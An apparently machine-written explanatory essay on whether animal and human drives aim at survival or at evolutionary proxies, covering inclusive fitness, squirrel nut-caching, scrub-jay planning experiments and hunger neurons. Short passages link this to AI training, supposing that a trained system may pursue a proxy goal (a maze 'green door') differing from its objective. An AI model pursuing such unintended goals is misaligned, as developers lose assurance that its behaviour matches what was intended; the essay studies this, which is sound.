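# Do human and animal drives aim at survival, or at evolutionary proxies for it?

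## Fitness, survival and proxies: three things a drive could be aimed at

A drive is an internal state that makes an animal seek or avoid something, such as hunger, fear or a squirrel's urge to bury nuts. Biologists explain drives by natural selection, because animals with them left more descendants than animals without them. That explanation leaves open what the animal itself is seeking. This is a question for biology, psychology and philosophy, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have also taken it up because they use evolved drives as evidence about what goals a trained machine might develop.

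When a monkey eats a ripe fig, one observer might say that it is promoting its own reproduction, since well-fed monkeys raise more young. Another might say that it is keeping itself alive, and a third that it likes sweet things. The eating alone doesn't show who is right, because in a wild fig sweetness comes with sugar, which provides energy and so improves the monkey's chance of surviving and breeding. The three accounts predict different behaviour only when these do not occur together, for example if someone offered the monkey a sweetened pellet with no energy in it.

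### Fitness and what counts towards it

The fitness of an organism, or of a heritable variant, is its expected contribution to later generations. The anthropologist Donald Symons, in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as a property of an animal's design, namely the average number of young that animals of that design would have. If lightning kills a monkey before it breeds, it leaves no young, but its fitness in this sense is the same as that of other monkeys with its design.

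We can calculate how differences in fitness spread a trait without considering what any animal wants. Suppose, for example, that monkeys indifferent to sweetness average 2.0 surviving offspring, that monkeys with a liking for it average 2.2, and that offspring inherit their parent's type. The ratio of likers to indifferent monkeys then grows by 10% each generation. If one monkey in a hundred has the liking at first, most will have it after about fifty generations.

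Relatives complicate the count, because they carry many of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton therefore proposed inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives, weighted by relatedness. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hamilton gives the weight as 1 for a clone, one half for a full sibling, one quarter for a half-sibling and one eighth for a cousin.

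Suppose a bird that tends only her own nest would raise four chicks. If she spends part of the season feeding her full sister's brood, she raises three, and her sister raises three extra. The helper's inclusive fitness goes from 4 to 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5, so selection favours helping. For a half-sister it would be 3 + ¼ × 3 = 3.75, and selection would favour tending only her own nest. Levin and Grafen (2019) set out the general condition, Hamilton's rule, in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*. A trait that reduces its bearer's offspring by *c* and increases the offspring of a relative of relatedness *r* by *b* will spread if *rb* − *c* > 0. Each chick is counted only once, so if the sister later helps in return, the extra chicks count towards the sister's inclusive fitness. Wild and West warn that crediting a helper with the help she receives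 as well as the help she gives overstates the advantage of helping.

This sum does not count survival separately. If the helper lost her fourth chick because the extra work shortened her life, the total would still be 4.5. A longer life raises fitness only through the young that the animal or its relatives go on to produce.

### Adaptations, proxies and survival goals

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce, whether or not it helps now. More precisely, Sober and Wilson (2011), in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, say that a trait is an adaptation for doing something if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it promoted doing that thing. They use the biologist George Williams's example of earthworms. Worms improve the soil, but their gut evolved because it fed them, so it is an adaptation for digestion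 and the better soil is a side effect.

Every claim of this kind is also a claim about an ancestral environment, the conditions in which selection shaped the trait. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, define this environment as a statistical composite of the past conditions that affected how well a given trait worked, not as a particular place or period. The human eye therefore has a somewhat different ancestral environment from the human capacity for language.

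A proxy is something a drive tracks, such as sweetness, that correlated with fitness in past environments but is not fitness itself. Symons gives a reason to expect proxies everywhere. He argues that selection cannot have built a mechanism that detects another person's age directly, only mechanisms that respond to visible features that reliably correlated with age for long enough. Likewise, a receptor on the tongue can respond to the sugar in a fig, but no receptor could respond to the fig's effect on how many grandchildren the eater will have.

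An animal has a survival goal if it represents staying alive as an aim and chooses its actions to achieve that aim. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the animal has drives that happen to keep it alive. A rabbit that bolts from hawks, foxes and fire may have a separate alarm for each. If it had a survival goal, it would treat all three as instances of the same danger, and would respond to a fourth threat as soon as it learned that the threat was deadly.

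### Why a behaviour evolved and what sets it off

Much of the confusion about aims comes from mixing up two kinds of explanation that can both be true of the same act. In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes, which explain how a behaviour works in the individual, from ultimate causes, which explain why the species has it. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, divided each in two in 1963, and Nesse (2018) arranges the result as a table in *Tinbergen's four questions*. The proximate causes are the mechanism and its development in the individual. The ultimate causes are the trait's history in the lineage and its effect on fitness. When the monkey eats a fig, the mechanism is a sugar receptor wired to circuits that make it want more, and the effect on fitness is the extra energy that sweet food supplied to its ancestors.

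Mayr's example was a warbler that left New Hampshire on the night of 25 August to fly south. The evolutionary explanation is that its ancestors inherited the same habit and reproduced successfully. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* points out that this explanation doesn't give the bird any goal, including reproduction. Biologists still argue about how cleanly proximate and ultimate causes separate, and Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, ask whether the dichotomy is still useful. But wherever one draws the line, the fact that a trait spread because it raised fitness doesn't show that an animal with the trait is trying to raise its fitness, because that fact is about the animal's ancestors.

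### Executing adaptations or maximising fitness

The best-known account of what goals animals have comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they wrote that individual organisms are best thought of "as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection shaped animals' inherited mechanisms over many generations. An animal's behavior at any moment depends on those mechanisms and the input they receive from its surroundings, and selection cannot otherwise adjust that behavior to the situation. The behavior will tend to promote fitness in situations like those that shaped the mechanisms, but may not in others.

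Tooby and Cosmides think some mechanisms probably do pursue goals, in the sense of seeking a represented state of affairs, but the goal will be something near at hand, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. They illustrate the mistake of treating people as fitness-maximisers with a woman, Susan, who salts her eggs. Someone making this mistake asks how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism produces a liking for salt, and how that mechanism matched the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the Pleistocene, the era that ended about 12,000 years ago.

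They go further and call fitness a goal that is probably impossible to build into any computational system. Symons supports this with an analogy borrowed from an opponent, Paul Turke, that a mind with the single rule "maximise your offspring" would resemble a chess program with the single rule "win". A program with no other rule could not choose a move, but a working chess program can represent winning and rank its moves by it, provided that it also has methods for judging positions. So the argument rules out fitness as an animal's only guide, but not as one represented aim among others. A person who has read some biology can certainly form that aim, though whether any animal actually has it is an empirical question.

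Symons's more durable contribution is his distinction between adaptation and adaptiveness. A trait is adaptive if it promotes survival or reproduction now, and it can be an adaptation without being adaptive. The human taste for sugar, he says, is an adaptation whatever it does to people's health today. Conversely, stepping out of the way of a truck is adaptive, but people did not evolve a truck detector. Even a trait that is functioning properly can be associated with fewer offspring. If fever helps mammals fight infection, those with the highest fevers may still breed less than those that never fell ill.

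Symons's most vivid case is the smoking of tobacco and cannabis among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Both drugs were recent arrivals. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked, which clearly harmed their health. The anthropologist whose fieldwork Symons cites knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Symons's explanation is that smoke acts on brain mechanisms that evolved without it, so he doesn't have to look for a hidden benefit, as researchers who expect behaviour to maximise fitness do. He regards such new conditions as natural experiments on what those mechanisms respond to.

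This line of thought entered the literature on AI largely through Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who used the slogan as the title of an essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. He argues that taste buds steered people towards sugar and fat when calories were scarce, and still do now that calories are plentiful. He adds that nobody trying to maximise genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless starving. He exaggerates, since one cookie has almost no effect on how many descendants a person has, but habitual overeating fits his point well enough.

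Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour suits an animal's circumstances, nevertheless model animals as if they did maximise inclusive fitness. They do so because, as Levin and Grafen explain, the assumption replaces a hard problem in genetics with a simple rule that an animal should exchange its own offspring for a relative's at the rate *r*. Researchers can then predict how many eggs a bird should lay, or how much food a cub should leave for its sibling, and test the prediction without knowing which genes are involved.

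They concede that the method has limits. It works cleanly when the effects of social acts simply add together. If two hunters together catch more than twice what one catches alone, it is unclear how much of the surplus each caused, and inclusive fitness is no longer clearly defined. Researchers also still disagree about whether a rival measure, "folk inclusive fitness", better describes what organisms appear designed to maximise. Wild and West, who reject the rival measure, call the idea of organisms as maximisers an approximation and stress the words "as if".

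With these terms defined, the two views conflict less than their slogans suggest. Tooby and Cosmides accept talk of maximising as a heuristic, as long as it is understood as a metaphor, and they compare it to physicists saying that a muon "wants to decay". A model of this kind can predict exactly how many eggs a bird will lay without identifying what the bird wants.

### Four tests of what an animal is after

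An animal's success does not show what it was aiming at, so experimenters have to arrange conditions in which the candidate aims lead to different behaviour. One way is to rear an animal without the relevant experience, such as a monkey that has never tasted fruit or watched another monkey eat it. If the monkey prefers a sweet pellet at the first taste, the preference cannot come from having learned that sweet foods nourish. This does not show what the preference is for, since it could serve an aim the monkey was born with. A negative result is even harder to interpret, because many adaptations need particular input to develop. A preference that fails to appear in a deprived animal may still be an adaptation.

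A more direct method is to separate the proxy from the benefit, for example by offering sweetness without energy or energy without sweetness. Tooby and Cosmides discuss an unplanned experiment of this sort in the Israeli kibbutzim. Humans appear to have a mechanism that dampens sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in the first years of life. Among our ancestors, those companions were mostly siblings, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. The kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups, and as adults they lacked sexual interest in one another, although they were suitable partners. The mechanism responded to early companionship whether or not the children were related.

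Such a result shows which cue controls the behaviour, but does not by itself show that the animal wants the cue for its own sake. A monkey might take an empty pellet by mistake, just as a shopkeeper who wants money might accept a forged banknote. The experimenter therefore has to give the monkey long experience of getting no energy from the pellet. If it still chooses the pellet, error becomes a less plausible explanation. The kibbutz case is strong because the people concerned presumably knew who their siblings were.

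Researchers use the devaluation test to find out whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. Suppose a monkey learns to press a lever for figs. The experimenter then takes it away from the lever and makes figs worthless to it, either by feeding it figs until it wants no more or by pairing them with sickness. The monkey then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers figs. If it presses less from the start, its pressing depended on a representation of the fig and its current value. If it presses as much as before, that suggests a habit triggered by the lever, though the same monkey may have pressed for the sake of figs earlier in its training. Passing the test shows that the monkey wanted the fig, but not whether it wanted it for the taste, to relieve hunger or to stay alive.

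Finally, an experimenter can set two aims against each other, for example by putting the sweetest figs within a predator's reach and bland food somewhere safe. The animal's choice shows which motive is stronger at those stakes, and varying the stakes shows how much of one it will give up for the other. The weaker motive may still be present, since a frightened animal can also be hungry. The aim behind the stronger motive can also remain unclear. A mother that risks her life for her young is putting something above survival, but it could be fitness or simply the infant in front of her. A persuasive case for a survival goal would need several of these results together. The animal would have to drop a proxy once it learned that the proxy no longer kept it alive, and take up unfamiliar means that did.

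### How training gives an AI system its behaviour

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine the output for a given input. Developers choose a training objective, the score that training is meant to raise. For a language model, this is at first accuracy in predicting the next piece of text. Later the developers usually add reward, a number that a person or a program assigns to rate the model's behaviour. Training changes the network by gradient descent, which estimates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would improve the score, shifts all the parameters a little in the better direction, and repeats this many times. The objective belongs to the training procedure, and the finished network does not necessarily contain a representation of it. An internalised goal is what a trained system pursues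 in situations where the training objective and its correlates no longer coincide. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in training has a green door. A program that heads for exits and a program that heads for green doors will earn the same reward, and the developers can tell them apart only by building a maze where the green door is not at the exit.

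## What a squirrel or a jay is after when it hides food

Food hoarding looks more like deliberate planning for survival than almost anything else animals do. A squirrel stops eating while nuts remain, hides the rest, and lives on them weeks or months later.

Hoarders store food in two ways. A hamster keeps its food in one or a few chambers of its burrow and defends them, which biologists call larder-hoarding. Jays and most tree squirrels are scatter-hoarders. They put one or a few items in each of many hiding places, or caches, and leave them unguarded. So many species eat nuts and acorns that a squirrel could hardly defend a single large store, according to Schrom's (2013) thesis on red squirrels in a Vienna park, *Raumanalyse von scatter-hoarding am Beispiel von Eichhörnchen (Sciurus vulgaris) im Spätherbst*.

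Schrom cites fieldwork by Luc Wauters and colleagues in which the red squirrels that recovered more caches were heavier and lived longer, and the females among them raised more young. She also cites Malte Andersson and John Krebs, who worked out in 1978 that hoarding can evolve only if the hoarder is more likely than other animals to recover what it hid. Suppose ten squirrels share a wood and each is equally likely to find any buried nut. A squirrel that buries one then has a one in ten chance of eating it, the same as each neighbour that did none of the work. For hoarding to evolve, the owner needs some advantage, such as a good memory or a hiding place that suits it better than it suits thieves.

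This explains why squirrels hoard, but not whether a squirrel hiding a nut is after descendants, survival, a meal in January or just a buried nut.

### From picking up the nut to covering it

A squirrel usually assesses a nut before eating or hiding it. It turns the nut in its paws and may flick its head sharply from side to side with the nut in its mouth, probably to gauge the weight and the chance of spoilage. Then it either eats the nut or carries it away from the food source and other squirrels and digs a shallow hole. Sometimes it abandons the hole and digs another elsewhere for the same nut. When it settles on a hole, it pushes the nut in, tamps it down with its front teeth, and covers the spot with leaves and loose soil, using its paws. Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding* gives typical times of 1 minute 24 seconds to cache a hazelnut and 2 minutes 24 seconds for a black walnut.

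Squirrels do not start caching until they have eaten their fill. Jacobs and Liman (1991), in *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, relied on this in an experiment with captive squirrels. They gave each squirrel 10 to 15 shelled hazelnuts, and the squirrels ate for an average of 23 minutes before burying any. When hungry squirrels dug nuts up again, some ate several and then started to rebury the others they found.

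A squirrel burying a nut, then, is not trying to relieve its current hunger. Evidence from hamsters also suggests that hoarding is a drive with its own controls. When Bartness and Clein (1994) deprived Siberian hamsters of food and then returned it, the animals ate about as much as usual but hoarded much more.

### What a squirrel does with its first nut

The best-known evidence that squirrels do not have to learn to bury nuts comes from Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, an Austrian biologist who reared mammals in isolation to see which behaviours would still appear. Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1963), *Angeborenes und Erworbenes im Verhalten einiger Säuger* ("The innate and the acquired in the behaviour of some mammals"), covered six species, including the red squirrel. According to Lernhelfer's *Kaspar-Hauser-Versuche*, a German reference work for schools, the squirrels grew up alone on powdered food and had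 never handled a nut. When they got one, they scraped at the ground, laid the nut down, covered it and tamped the surface, just as an experienced squirrel does. In his textbook *Ethology* (1970), Eibl-Eibesfeldt added that the squirrels went through these movements even on a bare floor, where they could not dig a hole and had no soil to cover the nut, which lay in full view.

Eibl-Eibesfeldt had earlier worked out how inborn and learned parts combine in a related skill, opening nuts. In *Über die ontogenetische Entwicklung der Technik des Nüsseöffnens vom Eichhörnchen* (1956), he followed 21 red squirrels and concluded that three movements were inborn: turning the nut in the paws, gnawing, and levering with the lower teeth to split the shell. A beginner gnaws the shell all over and tries to lever it apart even where its grooves make splitting impossible. With practice, the squirrel learns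 to gnaw along the grain of the shell and then to cut a groove on each of the two flatter sides, so that one push of the teeth breaks the nut in half. Twenty of the 21 ended up using this method, including animals that got their first hazelnut as adults. He attributed the shared method to the nut, which already has a shallow groove where a tooth grips best, and saw no need for an inborn plan.

The same paper describes what squirrels treat as a nut. Young ones picked up any object up to the size of a walnut that they could turn in their paws. They gnawed at wooden cubes, glass and cardboard dummies, and empty and wormy nuts. They gave up on the cubes soonest because cubes are hard to turn. With experience they learned to reject a bad nut after briefly sniffing and turning it, often by smell alone. Yet even experienced squirrels could not resist glass nuts, and tame ones regularly stole Christmas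 tree ornaments and hid them in the way typical of the species.

An ornament provides no food in January, so the squirrels that stole them seem to have been using roundness and a good fit in the paws as proxies for food value. But they might instead have mistaken the ornaments for food. Eibl-Eibesfeldt does not report whether they had tried to open one before hiding it, or whether they kept hiding ornaments after digging one up and failing to eat it.

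Critics of isolation experiments usually object to the word "innate". The psychologist William Verplanck argued in 1955 that the question of whether a behaviour is innate has no reasonable answer, because every behaviour develops through both genes and surroundings. Kohn argues that isolation removes only some experiences, so to show that a behaviour needs no experience, a researcher would have to stop the animal from experiencing anything. Leonard Carmichael went as far towards this as he could in the 1920s by keeping salamander embryos in an anaesthetic that stopped them from moving as they developed. An isolated squirrel can still practise using its paws, scratching the floor and picking up food, and it may need that practice.

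Lernhelfer adds that isolation harms animals and makes their development abnormal. This objection would be serious if the squirrels had failed to bury the nut, because harm might have caused the failure. It is harder to see how harm could produce several movements in a useful order.

The experiment bears on the question of aims even if it doesn't settle what is innate, because these squirrels had no opportunity to learn that buried nuts become later meals. They had never seen another squirrel bury a nut, buried one themselves, or dug one up when hungry, yet they went through the burying sequence.

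### Memory, value and season

Research on adult squirrels shows that burying food is not purely a reflex, even though a squirrel can start doing it without knowing what it is for.

Until about 1990, many biologists believed that squirrels found buried nuts by smell and did not remember where they had put them. Jacobs and Liman tested eight hand-raised male grey squirrels in an outdoor arena of 4.6 by 9.8 metres. Each squirrel buried about ten hazelnuts, which the experimenters dug up. 2, 4 or 12 days later, they put fresh nuts in the same holes and in an equal number of holes that other squirrels had used. The experimenters wore gloves, and the person burying the nuts did not know which holes belonged to the squirrel under test. The squirrel could therefore find nuts by smell, but could not use smell to tell its own holes from the others.

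To test whether squirrels dug up more of their own nuts only because they liked one corner of the arena, Jacobs and Liman drew a boundary around the nuts each squirrel retrieved and counted all the nuts inside it. A squirrel called Alvin retrieved seven of his own nuts and three buried by other squirrels, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The area he searched held nine of his own and six others, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, so he did better than he would have by digging there at random. The same was true in 15 of 17 trials after two days and in 12 of 13 after four or twelve days. The squirrels also favoured their own caches when another squirrel's was nearer. But every squirrel took at least one nut it had not buried, so they used smell as well.

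Jacobs and Liman point out that their experiment does not measure how much a squirrel can remember. A wild grey squirrel may bury thousands of nuts over an area a hundred times as large as the one in the experiment and return to some of them eight or nine months later.

How carefully squirrels handle food also depends on the type of food and the time of year. In *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, Delgado and colleagues (2014) gave peanuts and hazelnuts to 23 free-living fox squirrels on the University of California, Berkeley campus. Hazelnuts are larger and keep better, as Shaikh-Lesko notes in a summary of the study in *Behavior Brief*. The squirrels averaged 1.05 head flicks for a hazelnut and 0.71 for a peanut. They handled each nut for 5.0 seconds in summer, when food was scarce, and for 2.3 seconds in autumn. In summer they mostly ate the peanuts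 and cached the longer-lasting hazelnuts.

In a later study of where squirrels hide nuts, Delgado and Jacobs gave each of 45 fox squirrels four almonds, four hazelnuts, four walnuts and four pecans, according to Scientific American's *Squirrels Chunk Their Buried Treasure*. They reported in 2017 that the squirrels grouped their caches by type of nut, but only when they received all the nuts at one spot. Delgado's explanation is that an orderly arrangement is easier to remember, much as people find a long number easier to recall in groups of digits. The study did not test whether squirrels that sorted their nuts later found more of them.

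Other choices seem to protect the caches from thieves. Fox squirrels like to bury nuts in open ground, where the squirrels are exposed to predators. In Princeton Alumni Weekly, Jacobs suggests that this favours the owner, who can run straight to a remembered spot, while a thief would have to search slowly in the open. Robin and Jacobs, in *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels*, count this among several behaviours that reduce cache loss and the risk of predation.

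Jacobs regards choosing a site as careful analysis and more than a reflex. The squirrel certainly takes several things into account, but it could do so with quite modest aims. A rule such as "the heavier and sounder the nut, the further I carry it" would produce much of the pattern, and selection could have tuned the rule without the squirrel knowing why it works. These studies do establish that the squirrel remembers what it has done and that the nut's quality matters to it at the time of burial. A squirrel that only needed to perform the movements would have no reason to treat a hazelnut differently from a peanut.

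### How many nuts squirrels lose, and why

People who worry about advanced AI often use the squirrel as an example. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses it to illustrate drives that training might produce by accident. According to a footnote there, the few existing studies agree that squirrels lose at least 70 percent of their buried nuts, mostly because they seem to forget where they put them.

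Published recovery rates for squirrels vary too much to support a general loss figure of 74%. Wildlife Online, which compiles research on British mammals, gives rates from 26% (Steele and Smallwood, 1994) to 95% (Jacobs, 1989). The 26% rate, which means a 74% loss, comes from years with a heavy nut crop, when squirrels bury the most nuts and have the least need to dig them up.

An animal that fails to recover most of its nuts hasn't necessarily forgotten them, since other animals may have eaten them first. In *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*, Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003) reviewed studies of hoarding animals and found that thieves commonly took between 2% and 30% of caches a day. At a constant 2% a day, a squirrel with a perfect memory would lose about 70% of its caches in sixty days (1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 0.70). This calculation is not an estimate for wild squirrels,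 because the rate probably falls as thieves use up the easy caches, and many of the studies used caches made by experimenters, which no owner was guarding or moving.

A squirrel may also bury more than it needs. If it hides 3,000 nuts and needs only 900 in a mild winter, it will leave 70% in the ground even if it remembers every one. Burying extra makes sense because the squirrel can't know in October how hard the winter will be or how many thieves there will be, and each extra nut takes only about two minutes. Other nuts stay in the ground because their owner has died. Owners also move their own nuts. Jacobs saw wild grey squirrels dig up nuts in winter and bury them again, and an observer who checked only the original holes would count those nuts as lost.

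To show that squirrels forget, a researcher would need to observe a hungry one failing to return to a nut that was still there. Jacobs and Liman came closest to testing this, and they found no significant difference between squirrels tested after 4 days and after 12. Their trials were few and involved ten nuts in an arena rather than thousands in a wood, so wild squirrels may well forget many. But these studies don't support the word "mostly" in the footnote.

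The supplement also makes a more careful claim, that squirrels plausibly do not know that hoarding makes food available later. Given the isolation experiments, this is very likely true of a squirrel burying its first nut. It is less obvious for an adult in its third winter, which has often gone hungry to a place it remembered, eaten the food it had put there, and so had many chances to learn the connection. Even if it has learned the connection, it may not have it in mind when it buries the next nut. Researchers have studied that question mainly in birds.

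### Can an animal act for a need it does not yet feel?

The sceptical answer usually takes the form that the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis gave it in *Mental time travel and the evolution of the human mind* (1997). Drawing on earlier writings by Norbert Bischof, Doris Bischof-Köhler and Wolfgang Köhler, they proposed the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that animals other than humans cannot anticipate a future need or drive state, and so can act only on the needs they have now. A hungry chimpanzee may prepare a tool and carry it to a termite mound, because its present hunger can sustain the effort. According to the hypothesis, after a large meal it could not prepare the tool for tomorrow's hunger, whereas people can buy breakfast after dinner.

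Defenders of the hypothesis argue that a squirrel burying nuts on a full stomach is not the counterexample it appears to be, because the urge to hoard is itself a drive, active in autumn even without hunger, and so the squirrel is satisfying a present need. The behaviour of the isolated squirrels supports this argument, because they showed the same urge without any chance to learn what hoarding leads to.

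An experiment that could refute the hypothesis therefore has to meet two conditions. The animal's need when it acts must differ from its later need, and its choice must go beyond what an inherited urge alone would produce. Hoarding itself fails the second condition, but an animal's choice of what to hide and where may meet it. This is why psychologists turned to western scrub-jays, which hide seeds, insects and other items all year and readily do so in sand-filled trays in a laboratory.

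Scrub-jays were already known to remember their caches well. Clayton and Dickinson (1998) let them hide peanuts and wax worms, which jays prefer to peanuts but which rot. After four hours, the birds searched for the worms. After 124 hours, birds that had learned that worms decay searched for the peanuts. They must have remembered what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago. This is evidence about what a jay wants when it recovers food, while the 2007 experiments tested how it behaves when it hides food.

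### Tomorrow's breakfast

Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, housed jays in a cage with a compartment at each end. On alternate mornings each bird woke confined to one compartment, where it always got breakfast, or to the other, where it never did. The food was powdered so the birds could not hide it. One evening, without warning, the experimenters gave the birds whole pine nuts and trays in both compartments where they could hide them. The jays hid more nuts in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast. They had never been able to hide food there before, so they could not have learned the habit from earlier rewards for doing so.

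In another experiment, one compartment always offered peanuts for breakfast and the other dog kibble. When the jays got both foods in the evening, they tended to hide peanuts where they could expect kibble and kibble where they could expect peanuts, as a person arranging a varied breakfast would.

Jays could also behave this way with less foresight. A jay might simply tend to store food where it has found little food or been hungry, and to store each kind where that kind has been scarce. This would usually keep its supplies well spread, and the jay would only have to respond to the past. The jays in the breakfast experiment may also have been somewhat hungry on the evening of the test, so a present need could have been driving them.

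Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) tried to remove that objection in *Western scrub-jays anticipate future needs independently of their current motivational state*. They relied on the fact that a jay that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in it and hides less of it, but stays interested in other foods. All the birds ate food A until they were tired of it and could then hide both A and a second food, B. Before the birds recovered their caches, the experimenters fed one group its fill of A again, so that it would want B at recovery, and fed the other group its fill of B, so that it would want A.

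On the first trial, both groups followed their present appetite and hid less of food A. After the group that got food B had been through a recovery, it hid relatively more of A, which it had just lost interest in but would want later. The strict form of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis does not predict this change. Cheke and Clayton (2012) found a similar result in Eurasian jays, which chose foods according to what they would want at two different recovery times.

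But the birds did not hide the right food until they had recovered food at least once, which gave them a chance to learn. A bird that has just eaten its fill of food B gets a much larger reward from digging up food A, which it still wants, than from digging up more B. If that reward strengthens the tendency to hide A, the bird will hide more A next time, even if it doesn't want A at that moment, and without thinking about the future.

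*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) describes a simulated jay built from a few simple parts. It has a level of hunger for each kind of food, a memory network that stores what it hid, where and when, and tendencies to hide and to search that change with the rewards it receives. It never imagines a future state. Ordinary reward learning works poorly when hours separate an act from its result, but a stored record of the caching event can bridge the gap. Brea and colleagues ran the model through the procedures of 28 published experiments and concluded that memory and reward learning were sufficient to explain the results. This conclusion came partly from Clayton, who had taken part in the original jay work.

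A model that reproduces the data shows that foresight isn't needed to explain them, but not that jays lack it. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which the two accounts predict different behaviour. The feeding schedule was arranged so that a bird compensating for past scarcity would favour different trays from one that worked out which tray would be empty next. In two experiments the jays showed neither preference and spread their caches roughly evenly among the trays. This doesn't overturn the scrub-jay findings, because the species and procedure differed, but it does weaken the case that jays plan for breakfast in any robust way.

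Clayton, Dally and colleagues (2005) found that scrub-jays came to hide less of a perishable food when it had always gone bad by the time they recovered it. Emery and Clayton (2001) found that if another bird watched a jay hide food, the jay later moved the food to a new place in private, but only if it had itself stolen food in the past. The spoilage result again fits reward learning. The re-hiding is harder to explain that way, and some researchers take it as evidence that jays anticipate theft. Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012) responded with a simulation in which a bird moves its caches simply because being watched, or failing to find food, raises its stress.

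### The aims that remain possible

Present hunger is the easiest aim to rule out, at least for squirrels, because they bury nuts when they are full. Reproductive success is nearly as easy to rule out, because no result in this literature requires a squirrel or a jay to mentally represent its descendants, and a young squirrel with its first nut can't connect burying it with breeding.

When a squirrel first tries to bury a nut, its aim is most likely something like getting the nut tucked away, or even just carrying out the movements that normally achieve this. To bury nuts in order to stay alive, it would at least have to expect a later meal from them, and the isolated squirrels had no experience that could have taught them to expect one. They might have inherited the expectation along with the movements, but then their behaviour on the bare floor would be odd. A squirrel that wanted the nut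 safely hidden for later could see that it was still exposed, and would have reason to try elsewhere instead of making covering movements with no soil.

Experience may add to that. An adult squirrel that runs to a remembered spot in January wants food and knows where it is, and by then it may bury nuts partly to eat them later. Jays offer better evidence that later meals affect hoarding, because what a jay finds when it recovers food changes what it hides next. Rewards may simply have changed the jay's hiding preferences, or the jay may foresee wanting a particular food in a particular place. Even if it has that foresight, its aim is no larger than the next morning's meal.

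Correia and colleagues' experiment would be worth repeating with squirrels. If an experienced squirrel had eaten so many hazelnuts that it no longer wanted them, but began burying them because it would want them when it dug them up, a simple urge to bury nuts could not explain its choice. Researchers could also spend a whole season removing every nut a squirrel buried, while it watched. A squirrel that buries nuts to have food later should eventually stop, while one that likes burying them should continue.

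## Hunger, taste and the human desire for food

Eating is easier to analyze than hoarding, because researchers can separately vary an animal's need for food, the taste of the food and its nutritional value. They can make a well-fed mouse eat by switching on particular neurons, breed mice that cannot taste sugar, or put sugar straight into the stomach. These experiments show that the desire for food has several parts, some of which follow the body's needs much more closely than others.

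### Hunger as an unpleasant state

Much of what researchers know about hunger in mammals comes from studying AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. When an animal is short of energy, hormones such as ghrelin make these cells more active. If researchers activate them in a mouse that is already full, it starts eating greedily within minutes. Mice that lose the cells as adults stop eating.

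Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, tested whether mice dislike the activity of AgRP neurons. They gave well-fed mice two calorie-free flavoured gels and used light to switch on the neurons while the mice ate one of the gels. Afterwards, the mice liked that flavour less. The researchers also used a drug to silence the neurons in hungry mice, which came to prefer the flavour they had eaten, or the side of the box they had been in, while the neurons were silent. In another test, the light came on whenever a mouse entered one side of a box, and over several sessions the mice learned to avoid that side.

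The unpleasantness seems to be mild. The researchers could not train mice to press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to turn the neurons off, although a shock can teach animals to do this. The activity also did not put mice off a new taste, as nausea does.

Betley and colleagues also had mice work for food pellets. At first, well-fed mice with their AgRP neurons switched on by light pressed a lever about as much as hungry mice. Over 15 sessions, their pressing gradually fell to little more than it was without the light, though they still ate as much as before when food was free. Betley and colleagues think the pellets had lost value because eating normally quiets these neurons, and here the light kept them active however much the mouse ate. If so, a hungry mouse works partly to end an unpleasant state. These mice had no shortage of energy, so they were responding to a signal that usually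 accompanies a shortage.

### Why the sight of food quiets hunger

AgRP neurons start to quieten before nutrients from a meal reach the blood. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded the neurons' activity in mice that had fasted overnight and found that it fell within seconds of the mice being given a food pellet. On average, 96% of the fall came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had almost no effect. Peanut butter caused a bigger fall than ordinary chow, and did so even in well-fed mice, whose neurons did not respond to chow at all. The neurons' activity therefore depends on how appetising the available food is as well as on the body's reserves.

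Experience contributes to this response. The mice reacted to chow in their first test, but they had eaten chow before. They also reacted to chocolate, which was new to them, on the first trial, but by the fourth they reacted more than twice as fast. Betley and colleagues repeatedly gave mice a brief light and sound before liquid food. After this training, the signal alone lowered the activity, and eating lowered it only slightly more.

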